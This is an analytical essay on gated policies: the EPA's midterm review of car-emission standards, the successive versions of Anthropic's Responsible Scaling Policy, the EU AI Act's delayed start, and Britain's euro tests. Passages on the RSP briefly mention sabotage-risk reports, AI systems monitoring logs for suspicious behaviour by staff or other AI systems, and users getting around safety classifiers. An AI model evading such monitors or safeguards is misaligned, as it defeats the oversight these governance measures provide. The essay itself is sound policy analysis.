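### The midterm evaluation of car-emission standards

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no independent officer for the halfway review of its car standards. In 2012 it set limits on greenhouse gas emissions from new cars for model years 2017 to 2025. Technology costs that far ahead were uncertain, and carmakers had supported the limits on the understanding that the agency would review them halfway through.

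The EPA therefore wrote a midterm evaluation into the regulation. The agency's administrator had to determine by 1 April 2018 whether the standards for 2022 to 2025 were still "appropriate". If so, they would stay; otherwise the agency had to begin a new rulemaking, which could make them stricter or weaker.

The regulation listed the factors that the administrator had to consider:

- the availability and effectiveness of technology, and the lead time for introducing it
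- the cost to carmakers and buyers
- whether the standards were feasible and practicable
- the effect on emissions, oil use, energy security and drivers' fuel bills
- the effect on the car industry
- the effect on road safety
- the fit with the separate national fuel-economy standards
- any other relevant factors

The agency also had to publish a draft technical report, invite public comment and explain its assessment of each factor in detail.

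The EPA, the federal road-safety agency and California's air regulator released their technical report in July 2016. They found that carmakers could meet the standards mostly with better petrol engines, at a cost similar to or lower than the 2012 forecast. They also found that low petrol prices had led people to buy more large vehicles, which have looser limits, so the average car in 2025 would use more fuel than the agencies had predicted.

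On 12 January 2017, eight days before a change of president, Administrator Gina McCarthy determined that the standards should stay. Carmakers complained that she had rushed the process when the deadline was almost 15 months away. The new administration announced in March that it would reconsider her finding. On 2 April 2018 her successor, Scott Pruitt, withdrew it and determined that the standards were not appropriate and might be too strict.

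Pruitt's finding did not change the standards. California and other states challenged it, but in October 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed their case, *California v. EPA*. The judges held that the finding was not a final action, because the 2012 standards remained in force and the agency still had to justify any new ones. In the spring of 2020 the EPA and the road-safety agency issued the weaker rule, under which the standards would tighten by 1.5 per cent a year through 2026, compared with about 5 per cent under the old plan.

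Opponents could now sue, and they did. But after the administration changed again in 2021, the court paused the case while the EPA reconsidered, and the agency adopted stricter standards that December. The court therefore never ruled on whether the evidence supported Pruitt's conclusion.

### What the written factors constrained

The regulation did constrain the procedure. To change the standards, Pruitt had to make a finding, and the agency then needed a full rulemaking with public comment, which took two years. Carmakers had to plan for the original standards in the meantime. The technical report also stayed on the public record, so anyone could compare it with the later analysis. By the agencies' own figures, the 2020 rule's total costs and benefits were so close that the net result was positive or negative depending on how they discounted future savings.

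The factors constrained the conclusion much less. The regulation gave them no weights or thresholds, and the last factor allowed anything else that seemed relevant. Using the same list, McCarthy could emphasise that the technology existed and was affordable, while Pruitt could emphasise that petrol was cheaper than the agency had forecast in 2012, that few people were buying electric cars, and that higher car prices might keep drivers in older and less safe vehicles.

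A threshold would have narrowed the disagreement. For example, the EPA could have promised to keep the standards if they added less than $1,500 to the price of an average car and buyers would recover that through lower fuel bills within five years. Pruitt could then have disputed the cost estimate or argued openly for changing the criterion, but he could not have reached the opposite conclusion just by giving more weight to a different factor. The threshold would also have bound McCarthy if petrol had become so cheap that buyers would not recover the added price within five years.

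The regulation set a deadline for the finding but no earliest date. This let an outgoing administration decide early and made it easy for the next one to call the decision premature. A fixed period for the decision, such as the three months before the deadline, would have prevented both. It would not have stopped Pruitt, because he would have been in office by then and could have made the only finding.

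### Separating the finding from the decision

In the car case, one political appointee both found the facts and decided what to do about them. The same thing happens when a company judges its own product. It would have been better for a separate body, such as a National Academies panel, to report what the standards would cost and how much fuel they would save, and for the administrator to decide only whether those results were acceptable. A new administrator could still have reached a different decision, but would have had to base it on the same findings.

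Medicare's gate has this separation for costs but not for quality, which the secretary judges. The fact-finder needs protection from dismissal, access to the data and a question defined in advance. The fact-finder should not decide how much harm is tolerable, because an actuary or engineer has no more authority on that than any other citizen.

### Publishing the reasons for an override

An official who overrules a finding should have to publish the reasons before the decision takes effect. The official should name the criterion at issue and say whether they dispute the finding or accept it but give more weight to something else, because evidence can settle only a dispute about the finding.

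American law already does part of this. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change a policy without proving that the new one is better. But it must acknowledge the change and give a more detailed justification if it relies on facts that contradict its earlier findings. A staged policy can be stricter, for instance by requiring the fact-finder to publish a reply before the override takes effect.

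Published reasons also let people count overrides. If officials always overrule the criteria in the same direction, either the threshold is in the wrong place or the officials never intended to follow it. The policy can require a review after, say, the second override.

### When a court can step in

Courts are slow and poor judges of whether a car engine or an AI model is safe, but they are better at checking whether officials considered every criterion, relied on evidence and explained any change of mind. Such checks are enough to deter an official from ignoring the criteria, provided a case can reach a judge in time.

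The midterm evaluation made a finding against the standards harder to challenge in court than a finding in their favour. When the EPA designed the evaluation, it said that a finding in favour would be a final action, which opponents could challenge immediately. A finding against the standards would only begin a rulemaking, so anyone who disagreed had to wait for the new rule. This had some logic, since a finding against the standards changed nobody's legal duties. But supporters of the standards could not challenge the finding for two years, and by the time a court could have ruled, another government was rewriting the policy.

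A law could allow an immediate challenge to any finding that departs from the criteria, with a short deadline for the court. It should also say which rule applies until the case is decided. Otherwise a court may choose one, as happened with the German migraine app. Setting this default requires the same weighing of harms as setting the default for the trial period.

Medicare's rule against court review avoids these delays, but it means nobody outside the government can enforce the expansion test. That is easier to accept because the secretary can't expand a scheme without the actuary's signature. If officials can proceed at their own discretion, with neither court review nor a required signature from someone else, the criteria bind them only as long as they choose to follow them.

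## Keeping a commitment when competitors have not made it

A government can hold a whole industry to the same gate, but a company that sets its own gates binds only itself. The company also writes the criteria, judges the evidence and can change the rules. The longest-running test of such gates in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first AI company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, and had issued nine versions by July 2026.

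### The first two versions

The RSP began as a set of if-then commitments. It matched levels of capability with "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), sets of safeguards against model misuse and the theft of model weights. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models with more dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

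Anthropic expected that no company could meet the requirements of the later levels alone. It hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that crossing each threshold would produce evidence it could use to persuade governments to require the same safeguards of everyone.

The policy also had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how it changed between versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

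Version 2 also relaxed the testing rules. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one field, failed to design its tests to provide the promised sixfold safety buffer. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and it dropped the sixfold figure because the tests could not support a number that exact. Both changes were defensible, but a rule does little to constrain a company that loosens it after failing to meet it.

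Version 2 also stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, but it made the go/no-go decision more discretionary and harder for outsiders to check.

| Version | Date | Main change to the gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Ties capability levels to safeguards, with an implied pause |
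| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the escape clause and adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold into a lower and a higher one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Exempts ASL-3 security from having to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the implied pause and the lower AI research threshold |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Defines the remaining AI research threshold by the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity |
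| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

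### The gate that worked

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its newest models had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the RSP led it to develop better classifiers sooner, because staff knew that a launch depended on them.

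Anthropic's decision to adopt ASL-3 is the best evidence that a self-imposed gate can change what a company does. Anthropic treated an unclear result as a reason for caution, although a clear pass would have cost less. But it says it could put ASL-3 in place at a reasonable cost and without depending on anyone else, so the case is weak evidence about whether a company would keep to an expensive gate.

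Anthropic also narrowed the security standard in the month it had to comply. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the safeguards than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. That is plausible, but an outside body would have been better placed to make the change.

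### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the RSP with a new version and explained what had gone wrong. It had found capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, so it supported a long trial in a working laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such a trial finishes, stronger models are available.

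Anthropic's uncertainty about whether it had crossed its own threshold made it harder to persuade rivals and governments to act. The company had also hoped that governments would respond as the danger grew, but US policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.

The next safeguards would also have been much harder to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which said that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

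The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but every company can make the same argument, including the one with the weakest protections. How convincing it is depends on how far behind a pause would leave the company, which Anthropic did not estimate.

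The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Version 2.2 required a written case that risks were under control for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, which covered some of what the written case would have. Version 3 kept only a higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The Bank of England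 likewise replaced its unemployment threshold just before unemployment reached it.

### The charge of a broken promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this to be binding, and some accused Anthropic of breaking its word when it removed the language.

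Karnofsky, who set out the idea of if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he replies that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

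He is right about the text, but the escape clause applied only if a rival was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and it then required Anthropic to argue for regulation. In its February announcement, Anthropic changed the policy instead of invoking the clause. Even version 3.4 acknowledges that the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses and the others continue, "has not yet arisen".

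Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic's decision to drop the promise, but became more positive. They prefer dropping it openly and publishing more about its risks, as Anthropic did, to two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its models. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

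They still see a loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends a release will not have that effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Their verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how its rivals respond.

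Another option was for Anthropic to promise a pause with a maximum length, such as three months, which would have limited how much of its lead it could lose. It could also have made the policy harder to change. At present the board approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If weakening a rule required the trust's consent and six months' notice, Anthropic could not drop a threshold just as a model approached it.

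### A reason not to look

One of Anthropic's justifications is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring a threshold crossed would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a false alarm would harm a company nine times as much as a missed crossing. The company then does best to declare the threshold crossed only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. If milder consequences make the two mistakes equally harmful, it should declare at 50 per cent. With evidence as ambiguous as Anthropic's, a company might never reach 90 per cent.

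Making the consequences less burdensome weakens the protection that the threshold was supposed to trigger. The company could instead keep the burdensome consequence and let someone else judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. Medicare leaves this kind of judgment to its chief actuary.

### The problem with pausing alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to train a powerful model before its safeguards are ready. The table shows what each would gain, with A's result first. The numbers are invented and include each company's profits and its own share of any harm.

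| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A continues | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 8 by continuing and 6 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2, although each would get 6 if both paused. This is a *collective-action problem*, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off, and this version is called the prisoner's dilemma.

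An unconditional promise by A to pause doesn't solve the problem, because B can continue and get 8. A promise to pause only if B does is more effective, because B then gets 6 if it pauses and 2 if it doesn't. But A has to be able to see what B is doing. If A detects secret training with probability q, B gets 8 − 6q on average by cheating, so B should cheat unless A would catch it more than a third of the time. B also has to believe that A will keep its promise, since A could gain 2 by breaking it.

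A law can change the payoffs directly. A penalty of more than 2 for continuing makes pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. The penalty must rise with the gain from continuing alone. If continuing alone were worth 20 instead of 8, the penalty would have to exceed 14, and under a conditional promise A would have to catch at least 78 per cent of cheating.

Companies that fear the technology may have an easier problem. Suppose continuing alone is worth only 5, because a disaster would hurt the company that caused it. Each company then prefers to pause if the other does. With the other numbers unchanged, pausing is the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

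This confidence is harder to reach when there are more rivals. If a company has five rivals, each independently 80 per cent likely to pause, and one defector is enough to spoil the pause, the chance that all five will pause is 33 per cent. Each rival would have to be at least 92 per cent likely to pause before the company should join them.

Anthropic's public position resembles this easier case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus to mean that it will slow frontier AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort, not on its own. But outsiders can't easily tell which problem a company faces, because a company that would take advantage of a rival's pause also has a reason to say it would match the pause.

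### Commitments conditional on rivals

The current RSP contains two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

One commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is a sensible way to use a lead, because the company can delay without rivals overtaking it.

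The other promise to delay applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their overall protection and delay until it can. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but this third promise does not require a delay.

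These promises to delay leave a large gap, because neither applies if several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely. The standard of proof widens the gap, since Anthropic has to wait only if it has "clear" evidence about its lead or "strong" evidence about all its rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a promise applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so.

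A stricter version would make delay the default. For example, Anthropic could commit to delaying for up to three months unless an outside reviewer found that a rival was less than three months behind. Companies could also agree to let the same inspectors check all of them, which would give each the information it needs about the others.

### From company frameworks to legal duties

Part of the original plan succeeded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Some also built classifiers against biological weapons. These companies might have done this anyway, but the timing and similarity suggest that the RSP had some influence.

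In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive explains how a company can put pressure on others without a law (Amodei, 2026). He says that when new employees joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why, and those companies then became more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" probably works best for safeguards that set a company back less than losing good researchers would, and a long pause would set it back far more.

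Governments then made some of the voluntary practice mandatory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, through its code of practice, began to require developers of the most advanced models to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on those risks. A company can no longer save money by having no framework, so this part of the problem has eased.

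Requiring companies to publish a framework still lets each one choose its own thresholds, which was also the weakness of SB-1047. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as voluntary. It can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in the RSP, which is easier to change.

If all the leading companies make a promise together, none of them has to go first. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was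 considering whether to make it binding. Unless it does, a company that breaks the accord risks little more than its reputation.

Williams and Freund argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since only a rule for everyone would let it take the steps it says it can't take alone. Amodei's November essay partly does this by proposing a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on speed. Such a law would solve the problem between American companies but not between countries, and Amodei also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China.

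### Publishing goals and risk reports

Anthropic largely replaced the implied pause with public disclosure. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its models, including unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also sets goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress toward them, but it does not promise to meet them.

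Goals that a company chooses for itself can still lead it to act. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a deadline of January 2027 to build an internal method that would find at least as many serious ways around its safeguards as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reported meeting this goal in October 2026. But Anthropic chose the goal, did the comparison and announced the result, which is why Williams and Freund say it is grading its own homework. They suggest it could at least commit to minimum staffing or spending on the goals, or require board approval before releasing very capable models.

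Outside review makes the reports more useful. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two, the level at which it considers the automated-research threshold met. METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Outsiders without access to that report could not have known the figure was so close to two. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

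On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the policy also counts expected acceleration. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions prevented METR from describing some of the forecasts.

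Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to the following work:

- ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems
- systematic tests of whether its models have harmful tendencies
- internal attacks on its own safeguards that outperform those of paid outsiders
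- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review

It does not require a delay unless one of the conditional promises applies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself in a statement on 18 November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company's leaders of warning about uncontrollable systems in public while presenting self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic said twelve days after the statement that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

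The November declaration fits the argument that companies are more willing to admit crossing a threshold when the consequences are milder. But it is only one case, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Zinner found the declaration in a securities filing but found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. American law punishes companies that mislead investors, so the share sale may have prompted the declaration as much as the RSP did.

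## Planning for evidence that is late, missing or unclear

Anthropic often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the company's own thresholds. Most staged policies face a similar problem when a study overruns, goes unfunded, or ends without a clear answer. The default then applies for longer than anyone planned, and it often determines the outcome.

Anyone who benefits from the default also benefits from delay, as drug companies did when they were slow to start the trials they were required to run. A company can cause delay without hiding anything, by asking for another consultation or questioning a method. Ministers who prefer the status quo can do the same.

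Late evidence is worth waiting for only if someone has the job of producing it and can say when it will arrive.

### The EU's missing standards

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of how they are used, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or identifying people from their faces. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The duties cover data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products.

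The Act states these duties in general terms and relies on technical standards for the details. By late 2025 the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and testing bodies that member states had to appoint. On 19 November the Commission proposed to tie the start of the rules to the tools that companies needed to comply with them. European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) sets out how this would work:

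1. The Commission decides whether adequate support is available. This may include standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines.
2. If so, it adopts a formal decision confirming this.
3. The rules start 6 months after the decision for the listed uses, and 12 months after it for products.
4. If there is no decision, or it comes too late to matter, the rules start anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

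The proposal would have added a gate to a law that otherwise takes effect by calendar date. The gate had a measure and two backstop dates but no threshold, because the proposal did not define "adequate". The Commission would also have written some of the guidance and then judged whether it was good enough.

The decision could only have made the rules apply earlier than the backstop dates. To do that, it would have had to come before 2 June 2027 for the listed uses and before 2 August 2027 for products.

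### Why lawmakers preferred fixed dates

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament both rejected the trigger in March 2026 and kept only the two backstop dates. The two members who led the work in Parliament agreed that a delay was necessary but wanted "legal certainty and predictability", according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026). MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines* reports that their draft also removed the Commission's discretion to start the rules earlier.

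Businesses disagreed about when the rules should start. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, reports that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to standards and official guidance. Telecoms companies wanted a full year between the standards and the rules. Consumer and digital rights groups objected to the delay itself.

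The table shows when the rules for the listed uses would start under three designs, assuming the Commission confirms the tools as soon as they are ready.

| Tools ready | Six-month trigger, no backstop | Commission's proposal | Fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | June 2027 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| June 2027 | December 2027 | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| June 2028 | December 2028 | December 2027 | December 2027 |
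| Never | Never | December 2027 | December 2027 |

The fixed date and the Commission's proposal differ only if the tools are ready early, when the fixed date leaves people without the rules for longer than necessary. If the tools are late, companies have to comply without them under either design. A trigger with no backstop date would spare companies from having to do that, but it would also give anyone who dislikes the rules a reason to slow the standards down.

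Lawmakers therefore gave up a possible early start in exchange for a certain start date. They could have lost at most about ten months, because even a decision in late July 2026 would not have started the rules until late January 2027. The likely loss was smaller because the standards were already late. Companies no longer have to plan for a start date that could be only six months away. The trade seems fair, although it would have been worse if the tools had been nearly finished.

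The Commission did not compare the options in a published impact assessment. It said that the changes were technical and that there were no alternatives it could meaningfully test. But Parliament and the Council found an alternative within four months. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options.

### What the delay costs, and to whom

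The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It expected the Act's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same, because the proposal did not change which systems the Act regulates or what it requires of them. But delaying a protection by 16 months leaves people without it for that time. A critic quoted by Euronews (2025) warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan, or an insurer could charge them more because of predicted health problems, without the person knowing.

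Part of the effect is permanent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the change, exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start until its design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before that date exempts every later unit of the same model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged, while a rival that launches one in January 2028 must comply in full. The Act already had such an exemption, but the later start date gives companies more time to qualify. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

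The member states also benefited. They had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and they voted in the Council to give themselves more time. Euronews reports that the Commission cited their slow implementation as one reason for the delay.

### A default that forced a decision

The default also pushed lawmakers to move quickly. If they had not agreed in time, the original rules would have started on 2 August 2026, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Almost nobody in the negotiations wanted that. Parliament adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and reached a provisional deal with the Council in May. European Parliament Research records the final vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved the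 text on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

Moving quickly on the delay also meant rushing the rest of the package, which included a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people and new powers for the EU's AI Office. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, had asked for a separate, faster law on the dates alone. It argued that combining everything would make lawmakers choose "urgency over quality" and leave design flaws in place for years. The association has an interest in looser rules, but its criticism applies to any deadline with other measures attached.

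The final text also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on post-release monitoring by 2 September 2027. Companies would then have three months with the monitoring guidance before the first rules start, half the notice in the original proposal. The text sets no deadline for the standards themselves and states only that support should be in place "in due time".

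Companies may also doubt the new dates, since lawmakers moved the last ones less than a week before they took effect. Suppose that preparing early costs a company €1 million, which is wasted if the date moves again, and that being caught unprepared costs €3 million. The company should prepare only if it thinks the date is at least one-third likely to hold. If enough companies wait, they can reach the deadline unprepared and cite that as a reason for another delay.

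### Britain's five economic tests

Unlike the EU's delay, Britain's decision on whether to adopt the euro had no end date after 2003. Gordon Brown, then chancellor, told Parliament in October 1997 that the government supported joining in principle if the economic case was "clear and unambiguous". The Treasury would judge this by five tests. It ran them immediately, found that Britain was not ready, and ruled out joining before the next election unless circumstances changed fundamentally.

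In February 2001 Tony Blair, the prime minister, promised a new assessment within two years of the next election. The Treasury published it with 18 supporting studies on 9 June 2003, two years and two days after the vote.

| Question set in 1997 | Treasury's answer in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Are business cycles and economic structures compatible enough for Britain to live comfortably with euro interest rates for good? | No. The cycles had moved closer, but important differences remained, especially in housing |
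| If problems emerge, is there enough flexibility to deal with them? | No. Flexibility had improved, but the Treasury could not be confident that it was sufficient |
| Would joining create better conditions for firms making long-term decisions to invest in Britain? | Not yet. It would if Britain passed the first two tests |
| How would joining affect the competitive position of Britain's financial services? | Passed. The City of London would do well either way, and somewhat better inside the euro |
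| Would joining promote higher growth, stability and a lasting increase in jobs? | Not yet. This also depended on the first two tests |

Housing illustrates the Treasury's concern about joining the euro. Many British homeowners had large variable-rate mortgages, so a change in interest rates affected their spending faster than in most of the euro area. An interest rate that suited Germany and France could therefore have caused a boom or slump in Britain.

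The Treasury's work was thorough, but the Treasury did not specify what evidence would change the answer to yes. Nobody had defined "comfortably", or how much flexibility was enough. The first two tests also depended on each other, since an economy that moves closely with its neighbours needs less flexibility. The standard of proof favoured keeping the pound, because a good case for joining the euro could still fall short of "clear and unambiguous".

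### Why the verdict never came

Brown promised to consider in the 2004 Budget whether to run the tests again. He proposed no new assessment that year, and none was proposed in later Budgets. The Treasury had written the tests, judged the results and controlled when to repeat them. Brown was also more sceptical of the euro than Blair, and he got what he wanted by default, without another argument.

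The coalition government that took office in 2010 ruled out joining the euro, or preparing to join, during that Parliament. Britain left the EU in January 2020 without running the tests again. Blair set the only government deadline for a verdict, and the Treasury met it almost to the day.

A precise criterion might have given the same answer more openly. For example, the Treasury could have required British and euro interest rates to stay within one percentage point of each other for three years. Between mid-2003 and mid-2007 the Bank of England's rate was always at least 1.5 points above the European Central Bank's, so an assessment in 2006 or 2007 would have given a clear no. The test would have been crude, since two rates can be close by coincidence, but anyone could have checked it.

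Postponement may well have been the right result. After the financial crisis the pound lost about a quarter of its value, which made British exports cheaper, and the Bank of England cut its rate to 0.5 per cent, below the euro rate. Ireland and Spain used the euro, so they could not adjust in either way. Both had earlier gone through housing booms while euro interest rates were too low for them, much as the Treasury had feared for Britain. Joining would also have been very hard to reverse, whereas Britain could keep the pound and join later, so a high standard of proof made sense.

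The benefits of waiting came from keeping the pound, which the government could also have done by deciding against the euro. Sweden kept its currency through a clear decision in September 2003, three months after the Treasury's assessment, when about 56 per cent of voters rejected the euro in a referendum. A definite no might, however, have split a British government whose leaders disagreed and damaged relations with the rest of the EU, while "not yet" kept the option open.

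Uncertainty also had costs. The Treasury estimated that successful membership of the euro could bring a gain of 5 to 9 per cent of national income over 30 years. To achieve that gain, Britain needed to know which obstacles to remove and by when. Firms were also still planning for the euro, which was a waste of their money if the estimate was wrong.

### Backstop dates and rules that lapse

A *backstop date* is the simplest remedy, and the euro had one. Under the treaty that EU governments signed in 1992, the currency would start on 1 January 1999 if they had not agreed on another date by the end of 1997. They didn't agree on an earlier date, so the euro started on 1 January 1999.

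But people may lower the standard to meet the date. The same treaty limited public debt to 60 per cent of national income, unless the debt was falling towards that level fast enough. Italy and Belgium owed about twice that limit, but the other governments judged that both debts were falling fast enough and let them in. A backstop is therefore safest when the outcome it imposes is tolerable even if the evidence never comes.

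A *sunset clause* gives a rule's supporters a reason to produce evidence for it, but its opponents only have to block renewal. In 1994 the United States banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In a 2004 study for the Justice Department, researchers could not tell whether the ban had contributed to a fall in gun violence, and Congress let it expire that year. A permanent ban would have stayed in place with the same unclear evidence.

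The choice between these two depends on which mistake would do more harm. A measure should lapse if the greater danger is a needless restriction, and it should have a fixed start date if the greater danger is that a needed protection never starts.

### Deciding on partial evidence

Under a *duty to decide on partial evidence*, officials cannot use incomplete studies as an excuse for delay. Suppose the deadline arrives with a 25 per cent chance that a product is dangerous, and a false go would be twice as harmful as a false no-go. Advancing is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is below a third, so the official should say go, even though a longer study would give a more exact figure. Deciding on partial evidence raises the risk of error, so the duty works best where officials can reverse the decision later.

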